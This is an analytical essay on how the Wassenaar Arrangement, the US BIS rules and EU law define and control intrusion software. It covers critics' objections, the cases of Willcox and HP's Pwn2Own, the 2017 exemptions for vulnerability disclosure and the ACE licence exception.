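A ransomware key-recovery tool is more likely to count as intrusion software if the ransomware is well protected. Some ransomware leaves the encryption key in the computer's memory while it runs, and a tool can read it from there. If nothing protects the key, the tool has no protection to defeat and falls outside the definition. But the Dartmouth College computer scientist Bratus (2015) points out in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that ransomware also uses protective measures to hinder recovery. Defenders routinely have to develop ways around these measures, which can bring their tools within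 the definition.

An automatic exploit generator looks for flaws in a program and writes working exploits for them. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) explains why defenders want one. Complex software has many bugs, many of them useless to an attacker, and a working exploit proves that a particular bug is dangerous and needs fixing first. The method comes from program verification, in which a tool checks whether a program obeys a safety rule. The exploit generator instead looks for a path through the program that gives an attacker control, and the exploit it writes proves that the path exists. Because the generator is designed to produce intrusion software, it needs an export licence unless its makers make it generally available.

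A similar problem arises with fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. Bratus and colleagues think the entries cover them, while Anderson groups them with the exempt debuggers. He has a good case for fuzzers that only report crashes, as early ones did, but those found more crashes than defenders could investigate. A fuzzer that also works out which crashes give an attacker control is more useful to defenders, but it is also closer to the exploit generators that the entries control. The entries would probably not cover a general-purpose AI model that can write exploits, since nobody specially designed it for that, but they might cover a version trained further for that purpose.

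A security patch changes a program so that it runs new instructions from the patch's author. An ordinary patch, which replaces a file while the program is closed, still falls outside the definition because it doesn't hide from anything or defeat any protection. But some servers have to run continuously, so engineers patch their programs in memory while they run. The patching software usually has to find addresses that ASLR has randomised, and Bratus and colleagues argue that a reasonable judge would call this defeating ASLR. Microsoft's Detours library, which rewrites the code of running programs, raises the same problem. Engineers use it to repair and monitor software, and malware authors use it to attach malicious code.

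If a program's standard execution path is the one its developers intended, whether an exploit counts as intrusion software can depend on whether they put the flaw there on purpose. Teachers build websites with known flaws for students to attack. Such a website is not intrusion software, because it doesn't evade or defeat anything. But suppose a student writes an exploit that gets past ASLR and redirects the program. The exploit doesn't modify the standard path, because the developers put the flaw there for students to use. If a commercial product contained the same flaw by accident, the identical file would modify the standard path and count as intrusion software.

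The definition also misses some attacks. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that many exploits, especially for flaws in websites, don't need to run outside instructions. Suppose the hospital's website shows any patient's record to a visitor who changes a number in the address. A tool that collects all the records this way extracts data but doesn't have to hide from antivirus software or defeat ASLR, so it isn't intrusion software. Ruohonen and Kimppa overstate the definition's breadth when they argue that the clauses on data and execution paths cover practically anything, including intrusion detection software. To meet the definition, software must also evade monitoring or defeat protection.

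### The intent fallacy

Bratus thinks these difficulties all arise because the drafters wanted to describe a technical capability without referring to anyone's intentions. This approach is well established in export control, and it avoids having to judge intentions, which is hard. It doesn't work here, according to Bratus, because one can't determine a program's "standard execution path" from its code in the way one can measure a computer's speed.

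He argues that "standard" in computing describes how a program should operate, and that only the program's specification, which sets out what its developers want, can settle this. A path can be standard even if the program seldom follows it, because a program must also deal correctly with rare conditions, such as a full disk. Developers also keep old features that almost nobody uses so that older software still works. Attackers have used such features in several well-known cases, including Shellshock, a flaw in a widely used command program. The developers explained only afterwards, in some cases more than twenty years later, that they had not meant the feature to work that way.

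Asking the developers doesn't solve the problem, because they may be honestly mistaken about what their own program does. Engineers also can't, in general, work out a program's purpose from its code or confirm that the program will fulfil it. Only a handful of programs, written from the start using very special methods, can be checked automatically against their intended behaviour. If such a check worked for ordinary software, finding vulnerabilities would be simple, defenders could easily detect attacks, and nobody would need the export control. Advanced attacks make the distinction even harder to draw, because they increasingly manipulate systems that are operating exactly as designed.

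"Modification" doesn't narrow the definition much either, since debuggers, operating systems and patches all change execution paths. Bratus thinks the condition about defeating countermeasures also does little to narrow it, because researchers have little interest in techniques that existing defences already stop. He concludes that intrusion software is in effect anything that makes a program do something its programmers didn't intend, and a vendor can decide after the event what was unintended.

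This is a strong argument against treating the definition as a purely technical test, but a weaker one for the claim that officials can't apply it at all. Laws often depend on what somebody intended, and a web server's developers obviously didn't intend strangers to take it over. The more serious fault is that the definition depends on the wrong person's intentions. A licensing officer wants to know what the buyer will do with the tool, but to apply the phrase "standard execution path" she has to consider what the target's programmers intended. The hospital's penetration tester defeats the programmers' intentions even though she has permission. An AI filter that reacts to words such as "exploit" has a similar weakness, because those words don't reveal what the user intends either.

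### Why samples are not enough

The drafters left malware samples uncontrolled so that researchers could keep exchanging them. Bratus and colleagues reply that researchers also need to exchange the methods and tools behind the samples. They give the example of return-oriented programming, in which an attacker gets around data execution prevention by stringing together snippets of code already in the target program instead of adding new code. Vulnerability researchers had known the technique since about 1999 or 2000, and academic papers described it in 2007 and 2008. The first defences still did not account for attackers finding the snippets automatically. Vendors could not test their defences properly until researchers built compilers that automated the search.

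One sample would have shown a vendor one sequence of code snippets in one version of one program, and the vendor could have blocked that sequence and thought the problem was solved. A compiler shows that an attacker can produce another sequence the next day, but it is also a tool for generating intrusion software, so the control covers it. The analysis that explains the technique may count as technology for developing intrusion software, since Wassenaar's definition of "development" includes design research and prototype testing.

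Programmers also keep moving functions out of individual programs and into shared libraries and tools, which makes it hard to tell intrusion software from the tools around it. A post about the controls on the law site Just Security gives the example of a security auditor who has a rootkit and some code that installs it. It is unclear whether the installation code is a controlled delivery tool or just part of the rootkit.

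Publishing the analysis puts it in the public domain and removes the need for a licence. But researchers who find a flaw often want to tell the software's maker privately first, so that it can be fixed before attackers learn of it. A strict reading of the entries would therefore require a licence for the more careful choice. Officials did not necessarily read them that way, and King's list of items not controlled included bug bounty reports, for which companies pay outsiders who find flaws. Yet a year earlier, Goodwin and colleagues had concluded from British guidance that bug bounties might need a licence. Britain aimed to decide most applications within 20 days and 99% within 60, which Cross considered much too slow. In 2015, one British researcher left details of his exploits out of an academic paper for fear of breaking the rules.

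### What the drafters wanted

According to the Just Security post, negotiators said they wanted to restrict the systems used to spread and run intrusion software, including large commercial surveillance products such as FinFisher, but not the exploits and rootkits that researchers use. The post accepts that this was their aim but argues that the text failed to make the distinction.

Privacy International supported the aim and initially defended much of the wording. Its defence relied on the phrase "specially designed", under which a zero-day exploit isn't controlled merely because it may be useful for delivering spyware. The same applies to software that removes the restrictions on an iPhone. The scope of the control therefore depends heavily on a phrase that, as Privacy International conceded, most countries had not defined. The group remained concerned about commercial penetration-testing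 products and later called for licensing only of "strategically chosen, well-defined surveillance technologies", with explicit protections for research.

The concern about penetration testing was justified. In his 2017 briefing, King gave two examples of controlled items, malware toolkits for law enforcement and penetration-testing software. Britain had proposed the entry and followed the negotiations, so its government is unlikely to have misread it. The notes that members added later that year did not remove penetration-testing software from the control, and Bromley and Maletta's SIPRI paper reports signs that some governments apply the control to advanced penetration-testing tools and exploits.

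Anderson makes the best case for a narrow reading. He admits that the definition bears "more than a passing resemblance" to ordinary security work, but he finds FinFisher's and Hacking Team's products easy to recognise because none of them has any conceivable use in making a network safer. He advises officials to look at an item's advertising, customers and end use as well as its technical specification, and to check whether it works only as part of a spyware system. An official who looked only at the code might have had trouble telling FinFisher's FinTrack from BackTrack, the free collection of security audit tools it was based on. Anderson's advice is sensible, but it requires officials to judge purpose, which the drafters had tried to avoid. An exporter who has only the text can't be sure that officials will judge it as Anderson would.

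### Defining the target by the taking of data

Bratus and colleagues proposed replacing intrusion software with "exfiltration software". They argued that surveillance can't work unless data reaches the person doing the watching. Spyware could store the data on the device, but somebody would have to retrieve the device, which is impractical for watching many people. Their definition covers software designed to transmit data it did not create, unless the data's creator, a user or an administrator has given informed permission. It also exempts data that the system supplies as part of "routine and expected behavior". A second clause covers software that sends data out of a network when nobody responsible for the network has directed its installation or use.

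The new definition handles most of the hard cases better. The calculator proof, the exploit generator and the patch don't need to send anyone's data anywhere, and the sandbox and the key-recovery tool work with the permission of the machine's owner. The new definition also covers FinSpy directly, while the 2013 entries cover it only through its console and server.

The penetration tester is less safe. She has the hospital's written permission in a contract, but the proposal defines informed permission as permission given through an interface that clearly shows the purpose, the scope and all recipients of the data. Even if lawyers fixed that clause, permission would depend on how a customer uses the product, which the seller may not know when applying for a licence.

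The proposal also has problems that the 2013 text avoids. If governments controlled exfiltration software directly, researchers could no longer exchange captured copies of FinSpy without a licence. FinFly ISP puts spyware into downloads without itself sending the victim's data to anyone, so it might escape control, as would software that only destroys files. According to the proposal, phone apps are safe from control because users approve their access to data, but an app that asks for someone's location doesn't normally list every company that will receive it. The exception for "expected" behaviour also brings back the problem that Bratus identified a year later, because someone has to say what the system's designers expected.

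Goodwin and colleagues suggested controlling "intrusion delivery platforms", which exploit a process to gain access, evade analysis or protection, and allow unauthorised access or destruction. They would exempt testing with informed consent, which protects penetration testers, and sales under $1 million. The second exemption looks too generous. At FinFisher's minimum price, licences for the 77 computers in Bahrain would have cost about €90,000, so the sale might not have needed permission unless servers and support added a great deal to the price.

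In 2021 the European Union adopted a definition based on purpose, alongside the Wassenaar entries. Bromley and Maletta explain that it defines "cyber-surveillance items" as dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through their data. This excludes patches and proof-of-concept exploits that only open a calculator. Authorities can require a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item if it may be used for repression or serious violations of human rights. Up to September 2025, however, there were no reports that any authority had told an exporter to apply for a licence on this ground, so there is little evidence of how well the definition works when a seller describes a product as something else.

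## The US rule of 2015, the objections and its abandonment

The 2013 definition was already in force in the European Union when BIS proposed a US version on 20 May 2015 and gave the public two months to comment. BIS did not have to consult anyone, because rules on military and foreign affairs are exempt from the usual procedure. But it admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses, and asked them how many extra licences they would need and whether the rule would hinder legitimate research.

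### What BIS proposed

Under the terms BIS published in the Federal Register, a company would need a licence to export the controlled tools and technology to any country except Canada. Almost none of the usual licence exceptions would apply, apart from some for exports to the US government or on its behalf. Many of the products had been exported under an exception for encryption products. Companies would lose that exception but still have to go through the encryption review. BIS expected to make up for this by issuing broad licences for certain types of customers and destinations.

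Officials would look favourably on exports to US companies' offices in most countries, to established business partners in a list of friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They would decide other applications case by case, taking human rights into account, but would normally refuse a licence for any product that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". Applicants would have to explain how they had kept such functions out of a product, and BIS could ask for the relevant source code.

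The introduction to the proposal explicitly listed network penetration-testing products as controlled items and included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" in controlled technology. Published research stayed exempt, so this meant research that a company or laboratory kept private.

### Where the proposal went further than Wassenaar

BIS took some of these terms from the Wassenaar text and added others itself. The table compares the three versions.

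| Item | Wassenaar text | British practice | US proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit on its own | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Published software and research | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Mass-market software | Not controlled | Not controlled | Controlled |
| Other penetration-testing tools | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |

The Wassenaar list exempts mass-market software, meaning software that is generally available. BIS removed this exemption to match US rules on encryption software. In *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar*, Anderson (2015) joined Human Rights Watch, Access and three other groups in objecting that this "amounts to a unilateral control". An American firm would need a licence to sell a mass-market testing tool abroad, but a British competitor would not. A foreign buyer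 refused by BIS could therefore buy from the British firm, so the extra restriction would mostly hurt the American one.

The policy of refusing products with rootkit or zero-day capabilities was also BIS's own, since neither term appears in the 2013 definition. Wassenaar leaves licensing decisions to each member, so BIS could adopt the policy but did not have to.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015), a digital rights group, went too far when it listed penetration-testing products among BIS's additions, because Britain also required licences for testing tools that were not mass-market. Tom Cross, the start-up executive who criticised the British guidance, told iTnews that this requirement applied even to transfers within an international company. The foundation's objection about fuzzing, reporting vulnerabilities and jailbreaking (removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone)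 was stronger. It said that the British rules did not cover these activities, but that officials could read the US proposal as covering them.

### How the rule would have hindered defenders

In his comment to BIS, Bratus (2015) described how the rule would affect his laboratory at Dartmouth. His group had studied the security of "smart grid" devices for electricity networks, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get access to them. A group that signs such an agreement can't publish everything it finds, so it can't rely on the exemption for published research. Many of his graduate students were foreign nationals. If an American colleague taught one of them to develop an exploit for such a device, that would be a deemed export, and BIS confirmed that it would make no exception for deemed exports. The laboratory would have to get a licence, keep the student off the project or stop working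 with the manufacturer.

Google had the same problem on a much larger scale. Martin and Willis (2015), an export lawyer at the company and a member of its Chrome security team, wrote that it would have to request thousands, maybe tens of thousands, of licences. Its engineers work in many countries and discuss flaws by email, in bug-tracking systems, in chat and sometimes in person. BIS estimated that the standard application form took 58 minutes to complete. At that rate, 10,000 applications would take about 9,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people, not counting the time lawyers would spend deciding which conversations needed a licence. Google opposed the rule and had no reason to choose a low estimate. The broad licences BIS expected to issue might also have covered many of these exchanges at once.

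Even if BIS was sure to grant a licence, it might come too late. Bratus quotes an example from Iván Arce, a co-founder of the security firm Core Security Technologies. An American company has bought Canvas, a commercial penetration-testing tool that includes an exploit for a recently disclosed flaw. The security administrator at its foreign subsidiary wants to know which of her 3,000 devices an attacker could break into. Headquarters can apply for a licence to send her Canvas, but that could take several weeks. It can also run the tool from the United States, but then it probably has to loosen some of the network's defences to let the traffic through. It may still need a licence, depending on what the payload does. Meanwhile, criminals can attack the devices without waiting for a licence.

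The rule would also make private teaching harder. Anything speakers released at an open conference was exempt, but many speakers at hacking conferences such as Black Hat also give paid courses that last a day or more, and they typically don't release the course materials. Bratus calls these courses the leading conferences' main source of revenue. If a course explained how to develop intrusion software, the teacher would need a licence before admitting a foreign student.

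Under the rule, a researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product could send the company an exploit without a licence, but might need one to explain how it worked. Without the explanation, the company would have to work it out itself. Bratus points to publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that manufacturers first rated as minor and later, after several exchanges with the researcher, as critical. The manufacturers made these mistakes even though the researchers were free to explain everything.

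A researcher could avoid the licence if both sides understood that the details would become public. Publication may be dangerous for industrial control systems, because their operators often can't repair them quickly and don't want attackers to read the details. Martin and Willis asked for a permanent exception for anyone who reports a flaw to a manufacturer so that it can be fixed. This would have removed the problem without exempting any spyware seller.

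The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015) added two constitutional objections in its comments. It argued that requiring a licence before researchers could share knowledge was a prior restraint on speech, and that a rule with criminal penalties must be clear to a person of ordinary intelligence. It relied partly on the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's challenge to export controls on encryption source code, which it had supported in the 1990s. The 2015 proposal never took effect, so no court ruled on these arguments against it.

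### What BIS's answers settled

BIS tried to calm the critics with a list of frequently asked questions, which had 32 entries by July. It mainly said that researchers could export exploits and malware samples freely, as in the Wassenaar text. Bratus and Anna Shubina wrote notes on 16 of the answers and argued that those answers left the rule too vague and too broad.

BIS said that technical data for creating an exploit that could "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures" would need a licence, but information about how to search for a vulnerability, what caused it and how to test it would not. The proposal's introduction described a broader rule, which covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities as well as on their exploitation. Martin and Willis did not trust the narrower description, and thought that information about a vulnerability could sometimes be controlled.

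Bratus also thought that the distinction applied the control to the most useful research. Manufacturers give low priority to flaws that existing protections make harmless, and want to hear about the ones that attackers can exploit despite those protections. To show that a flaw can be exploited in this way, a researcher has to produce the kind of information for which BIS wanted to require a license.

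In one answer, BIS misdescribed the definition of intrusion software by writing that it explicitly excluded antivirus software, which BIS called a monitoring tool. The exclusions cover items such as debuggers and hypervisors, and the definition mentions antivirus software only as an example of what intrusion software is designed to avoid. Ordinary antivirus software probably did fall outside the control, because it doesn't normally hide from monitoring or defeat protections, but exporters could not have learned this from the list of exclusions.

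BIS's answers about zero-days were consistent with one another but had a strange result. Anyone could export a zero-day exploit by itself, but if a company built the same exploit into a controlled product, BIS would presume that the product was offensive and normally refuse a licence. BIS didn't expect "many, or any" applications for products that supported zero-days. But as Anderson and the other signatories explained, researchers often disclose a flaw by releasing a module for a penetration-testing framework, a program that can load exploits from many authors. The framework's makers may have no way to stop it from loading a zero-day. A policy aimed at a few offensive products might therefore have applied to many ordinary testing tools.

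Officials' public statements did not clear this up. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's first response to the proposal, Randy Wheeler, the BIS director responsible for information technology controls, said on a conference call that vulnerability research was generally not controlled. But she said the rule would cover software used to help develop zero-days for sale. Researchers use the same software to prove academic findings, and the foundation commented that the only difference between an academic exploit and one for sale was a price tag. In its formal comments, it said researchers would be better off with a clear rule they disagreed with than with one they couldn't understand.

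### Two cases outside the United States

The US rule was not in force, so all the harms the commenters described were predictions. The two best-known cases of the 2013 controls hindering research arose under British and Japanese law.

In the British case, Grant Willcox left exploits out of his paper. He was an undergraduate studying ethical hacking at Northumbria University, and his dissertation tested EMET, a free Microsoft tool that makes programs harder to exploit. He modified three published exploits to get past it. According to iTnews' *Researcher withholds exploit details over export control concerns*, his supervisor and second marker worried that somebody might use the results to attack companies. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) quotes the ethics review, which found publication "too risky for the University".

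Willcox considered giving the exploits only to responsible researchers and companies, but he believed he needed a licence to send them outside Britain. Nobody consulted a lawyer. The university's objection to publication didn't depend on export law, and he told Threatpost, a security news site, he had also feared losing his degree.

He published the censored version on 1 July 2015 and asked the customs authority whether he could release the rest. It referred him to the business department, which passed his question to the Export Control Organisation. His blog post *Final Year Dissertation Paper Release* (tekwizz123, 2015) says the answer arrived on 26 July. Publication was exempt, and officials did not consider exploits controlled anyway. He released the full paper the same day. The documented effect of the export rules is thus a delay of less than four weeks after the first release, for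 which the university was partly responsible. He had also wanted comments on his exploits from experts abroad while he was writing, but went without them because he had misunderstood the law.

The Japanese case involved more money. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative sponsored Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into popular products. In September 2015, the organiser announced in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* (Ruiu, 2015) that the company would not take part in the mobile phone contest in Tokyo that November because its lawyers were concerned about how Japan had implemented the Wassenaar wording. HP confirmed this to Threatpost. At the contest, the company buys each exploit as soon as a researcher has demonstrated it and immediately passes the details to the product's manufacturer. Its research manager, Jewel Timpe, said it had found no easy way to get licences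 that quickly.

Ruiu said that HP had spent more than $1 million on legal research, but Timpe would not confirm the figure. Ruiu planned to hold a smaller contest without HP. The company still intended to sponsor the next one in Vancouver because Canada, also a Wassenaar member, had clearer rules. This suggests that how a country applied the entry mattered as much as the entry itself. In *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo*, Gorenc (2017) announced that the Zero Day Initiative would run the contest in Tokyo in November 2017. Wassenaar members did not agree on an exemption for vulnerability disclosure until the following month, so the 2013 entry did not make such a contest impossible in Japan.

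The British authorities told Willcox that he needed no licence, and HP did not claim that Japan had refused it one. In both cases, people gave up or postponed work that was or may have been lawful because they couldn't tell what the rules required. There were probably other cases, since researchers who drop a project rarely announce it. The two cases don't support the worst predictions about the US rule, but they can't refute them either, because neither Britain nor Japan had adopted BIS's extra restrictions.

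### The case for some control

Many critics of the proposal still wanted governments to control spyware. Anderson and his fellow signatories reminded BIS why the entries existed. In July 2015, two weeks before the comment period ended, documents leaked from the Italian spyware firm Hacking Team showed that its customers included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and two countries under sanctions, Sudan and Russia.

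The signatories conceded that licences would not end the trade or stop producers outside Wassenaar. But they thought spyware made in member states was often more sophisticated than the alternatives. If that is true, a government that can't get a licensed product has to settle for something worse. They added that officials learn from licence applications who is selling what to whom, even when nobody blocks the sale.

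They wanted a rule that was looser than BIS's for defenders and stricter for governments. They asked for the mass-market exemption and for broad, long-lasting licences covering penetration-testing products for customers outside government. They opposed favourable treatment for any government, including close allies, and wanted officials to refuse licences by default for customers with a record of abusing human rights. They also noticed that BIS's definition of a government customer left out telecommunications companies and internet providers, which was a serious gap because researchers had found FinFisher equipment in the network of Turkmenistan's telecommunications company.

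Privacy International, which had welcomed the 2013 entries, likewise asked BIS to consider the developer's intent and the end use. Even Cisco, a large maker of network equipment, said it understood the government's concern about exports of "weaponized software". Its director of global government affairs added that Cisco needed attackers' tools and techniques to test its own defences, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The security industry files formal objections to Wassenaar proposal*.

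Ruiu objected more strongly, telling Threatpost that Wassenaar "stops the good guys and doesn't do diddly to the bad guys". He was right about criminals, who don't apply for export licences, and the joint comment also advised BIS not to use export controls against them. But a firm such as Hacking Team has an office, employees and sales brochures, and mostly sells to governments. Its home government can require it to apply for a licence and punish it if it doesn't.

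### How the government retreated

The public docket lists 264 comments. According to the law firm Wiggin, Assistant Secretary of Commerce Kevin Wolf later told Congress that "virtually all of them" were negative. The count mainly reflects how well opponents organised, but the comments also gave BIS the information it had said it lacked. By the end of July 2015, BIS had decided to rewrite the proposal. Rapid7, which develops the Metasploit testing framework, praised BIS for listening and expected a revised draft and another consultation. It noted that the United States had not proposed the entry but had to apply it somehow unless Wassenaar members dropped it.

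In rewriting the rule, BIS could restore the mass-market exemption and delete the policy on zero-days, but it could not change the definition of intrusion software, or the control on technology for developing it, without the agreement of the other 40 Wassenaar members. Martin and Willis had already argued that only a change to the Wassenaar text would solve the problem.

Wiggin reports that more than a hundred members of Congress signed a letter urging Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, to stop the proposed changes. On 12 January 2016, two House subcommittees held a joint hearing with eight witnesses from government and industry. According to the trade association CompTIA, which had submitted a comment on the proposal, all eight agreed that it needed significant changes, and all the industry witnesses wanted the government to renegotiate the underlying agreement.

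The administration gave way within weeks and decided to renegotiate the controls, as Langevin (2016) told the House on 29 February in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*. According to the law firm Steptoe, the secretary of commerce wrote to industry associations in March that the United States had proposed eliminating the controls on certain intrusion software items. Rapid7 (2016) suggested new wording the same month. The other Wassenaar members did not agree to drop the entry, and instead amended it in 2017.

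BIS never made the 2015 rule final or published a second draft, although people often say that the United States withdrew it. Many of the products remained subject to the older controls on encryption, and the 2013 entry stayed on the Wassenaar list and in force in Britain, Japan and other member states. BIS did not return to the subject until 21 October 2021, when it issued controls based on the amended text, with a new licence exception. Wilson Sonsini's *Intrusion Preclusion* (2021) calls these controls "long-awaited". They took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the United States had agreed to the entry. BIS had promised in 2015 that the rule would put American companies on a level playing field with foreign competitors. In the years without it, only the foreign competitors had to apply for licences under the entry.

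## Exempting defenders by purpose and by customer

In 2017 the Wassenaar members kept the entry on intrusion software but agreed on exemptions that depend on why someone sends a tool or an explanation and who receives it.

### The 2017 amendments

Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, reports that the American delegation took technical experts from the security industry to the December 2016 meeting but failed to persuade the other 40 members to narrow the entry. Lawmakers from both parties urged the Trump administration to try again, and a year later the plenary agreed to three changes.

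One change concerned the tools used with intrusion software. The 2013 entry covered anything specially designed to operate or communicate with such software, and members replaced both terms with "command and control". Suppose a researcher builds a server that impersonates a spyware operator's, so that infected phones report to her and she can warn their owners. Her server communicates with intrusion software but gives it no orders, so it arguably fell under the old wording and escapes the new one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) later said that the change aimed the control more specifically at tools that people can use maliciously.

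Members also exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it repaired, or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for handling it. Both definitions require a suitable purpose and recipient. A researcher can therefore explain an exploit to the foreign company whose product it breaks, something Google asked for in 2015. Two researchers who swap techniques out of curiosity don't qualify, because neither is responsible for repairing anything.

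The third change exempted software that only provides updates or upgrades. The update must run only with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, and it must not turn the updated program into intrusion software or a controlled tool. This addresses most of the concern about engineers who patch running servers.

### What stayed under control

The members left the definition of intrusion software unchanged. Hinck thought it unclear how the new language would help legitimate security tools used for anything other than disclosure and incident response. The law firm Steptoe (2021) points out that the exemption for those two activities covers technology but not hardware or software. For example, a researcher can tell a foreign manufacturer how her exploit gets past a sandbox, but the software used to generate it is still on the control list.

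Penetration-testing tools also stayed on the control list. Bromley and Maletta note that attackers can repurpose some of them, which may explain why some governments appear to apply the entry to advanced ones. American officials read it more narrowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) say that the entry covers testing tools specially designed to launch exploits that count as intrusion software, but not port scanners and packet sniffers, which only look at a network, or vulnerability scanners that report flaws without exploiting them.

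The officials added that a testing tool is not controlled unless its makers designed it to avoid detection by monitoring tools. The definition is broader, since it also covers software that defeats protections such as ASLR without avoiding detection. An exporter who relied on the officials' answer would probably be safe in the United States, but another country's officials might interpret the definition differently.

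### The American licence exception as a series of questions

BIS published its rule on 21 October 2021, brought it into force on 7 March 2022 and finalised it that May. By default, according to Steptoe, anyone exporting the intrusion-software items needs a licence for every country except Canada. The new License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) removes that requirement for most sales. Exporters decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exception, and don't have to file anything with BIS to use it.

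ACE relies on lists of countries. Group E contains embargoed countries, which in 2021 were Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Group D has five overlapping parts: D:1 for national security concerns, D:2 to D:4 for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. China is in both D:1 and D:5. The exception had not changed by August 2026, according to the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the government's online version of its regulations. An exporter can work through it by answering six questions:

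1. Do the new entries cover the item at all? They do not cover published software, exploits, or technology sent for disclosure or incident response. Tools with working encryption usually fall under older encryption rules instead.
2. Is the destination in group E? If so, ACE does not apply.
3. Is the customer part of a government in group D, or acting for one? If so, ACE does not apply, apart from narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
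4. Is the customer a private one in D:1 or D:5? If so, ACE applies to intrusion-software items only if the customer belongs to a favoured class or the purpose qualifies. The favoured classes are subsidiaries of US companies, financial firms, insurers and civil medical institutions.
5. If a private customer in D:1 or D:5 isn't favoured, is the export for vulnerability disclosure or incident response? If so, ACE applies.
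6. Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator? If so, ACE does not apply, whoever the customer is.

"Government" here includes state research institutes, and also utilities, airlines and arms dealers if a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. The final rule in the Federal Register (2022) removed every favoured customer, including banks and hospitals, from the definition of a government end user, so a state-owned hospital in China appears to qualify for ACE as a hospital.

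The sixth question matters most for spyware. An American firm that sold a phone-hacking tool to the German police could not use ACE, because the owners of the phones would not have agreed. A judge's warrant would make no difference, since the rule mentions only the owner, operator or administrator of the system being hacked. The firm would have to apply for a licence, even though Germany is an ally.

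### One vendor and three customers

A hypothetical American vendor sells a penetration-testing product that delivers exploits and directs the code that then runs on a compromised machine. A German bank, a private electronics manufacturer in China and an Israeli government ministry each order it, saying they want to test their own networks. The table shows how the export controls apply to each order, both for a version without encryption and for one that encrypts its traffic.

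| Customer | Version without encryption | Encrypted version |
|---|---|---|
| German bank | No licence | No licence |
| Private Chinese manufacturer | Licence needed | No licence |
| Israeli ministry | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The bank is the easy case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* places Germany in groups A:1 to A:5, which contain members of Wassenaar and similar arrangements, and not in group D. So the vendor only has to consider whether it has reason to know of unauthorised use. It makes no difference that the customer is a bank, because any private German company would get the same answer.

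The Chinese manufacturer needs a licence because it makes electronics and China is in Country Groups D:1 and D:5. In its answers, BIS rejected the idea that a tool qualifies as disclosure or incident response whenever the buyer wants to improve its security. If the manufacturer's response team needed the tool to deal with a break-in, the vendor could probably send it without a licence. A private hospital in Shanghai could buy it for routine testing without a licence. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Issues Rule to Restrict Cyber Hacking Tools* describes the rule as barring sales of such tools to countries like Russia and China without a licence, but that leaves out the exemption for hospitals, insurers and banks.

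A customer's guests can also determine whether a licence is required. BIS gives the example of a security professional who trains a corporate partner's defenders in a D:1 country. ACE lets her share controlled software and information with the defenders, but if a few local officials attend with technical consultants who work for that government, she needs a licence before she releases any of it to them.

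Israel is in D:2, D:3 and D:4, so its ministries count as restricted government customers. Without a licence, its national incident response team could receive the product to respond to an attack, but its police could receive only "digital artifacts", meaning traces found on a system that show what an intruder did there, and only to investigate an attack on a favoured customer such as a bank.

A private Israeli company would need no licence, because Israel is in neither D:1 nor D:5. Under the country lists alone, Israel's spyware makers would not need one either. But two weeks after publishing the rule, the United States put two of them, NSO Group and Candiru, on its Entity List, which imposes licence requirements on named companies wherever they are. Bromley and Maletta note that other countries would call such a measure a sanction.

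### How encryption changes the answer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept tools with working encryption under its older rules, and commercial testing products often encrypt their files and traffic. According to a BIS summary of those rules, an encrypted network penetration tool needs a licence only if the customer is a government outside a list of favoured countries or is in an embargoed country. The private manufacturer in China fits neither description, so encryption makes the product easier to sell there. This is odd, because encryption, if anything, makes a tool more useful to an attacker by hiding his instructions from anyone watching the network.

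BIS explained in its Federal Register notice of May 2022 that exporters could have escaped the test of unauthorised use by adding encryption to a controlled tool, so it wrote the same test into the encryption exception. It did not add the restriction on private customers in D:1 and D:5 to that exception. For vendors whose products already used encryption, the new entries therefore changed less than the long list of conditions suggests. These vendors still have to classify their products in parts, because the finished, encrypted tool can fall under one set of rules and some of its source code under another.

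The rule also covers only exports of goods, software and technology. According to BIS's answers, an American tester who, with permission, attacks a foreign client's network from a server in the United States exports nothing. Bromley and Maletta report a wider debate about customers who use controlled software through the cloud without downloading it, and say that some spyware companies appear to sell their products this way. AI companies supply hosted models this way too, so a rule about sending copies abroad might not apply to them either.

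### The European test of likely abuse

The European Union took a different approach in its dual-use regulation, which came into force in September 2021, a month before BIS published its rule. Article 5, a catch-all provision, lets authorities require a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item that may be intended for repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If an exporter's own checks find such a risk, the exporter must tell the authorities, who decide whether it needs to apply for a licence.

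The two tests can lead to different results. Spyware that a government uses against a dissident fails both. Police spyware used lawfully against a drug gang might pass the European test, but the seller couldn't use ACE because the gang hasn't given permission. A kit for encrypting a hospital's files and demanding a ransom also fails the American test, but the European catch-all probably doesn't cover it because the kit isn't designed for covert surveillance. In the American system, human rights matter mainly once an exporter has to apply for a license. Since 2020, BIS has been able to weigh them when reviewing applications for any item.

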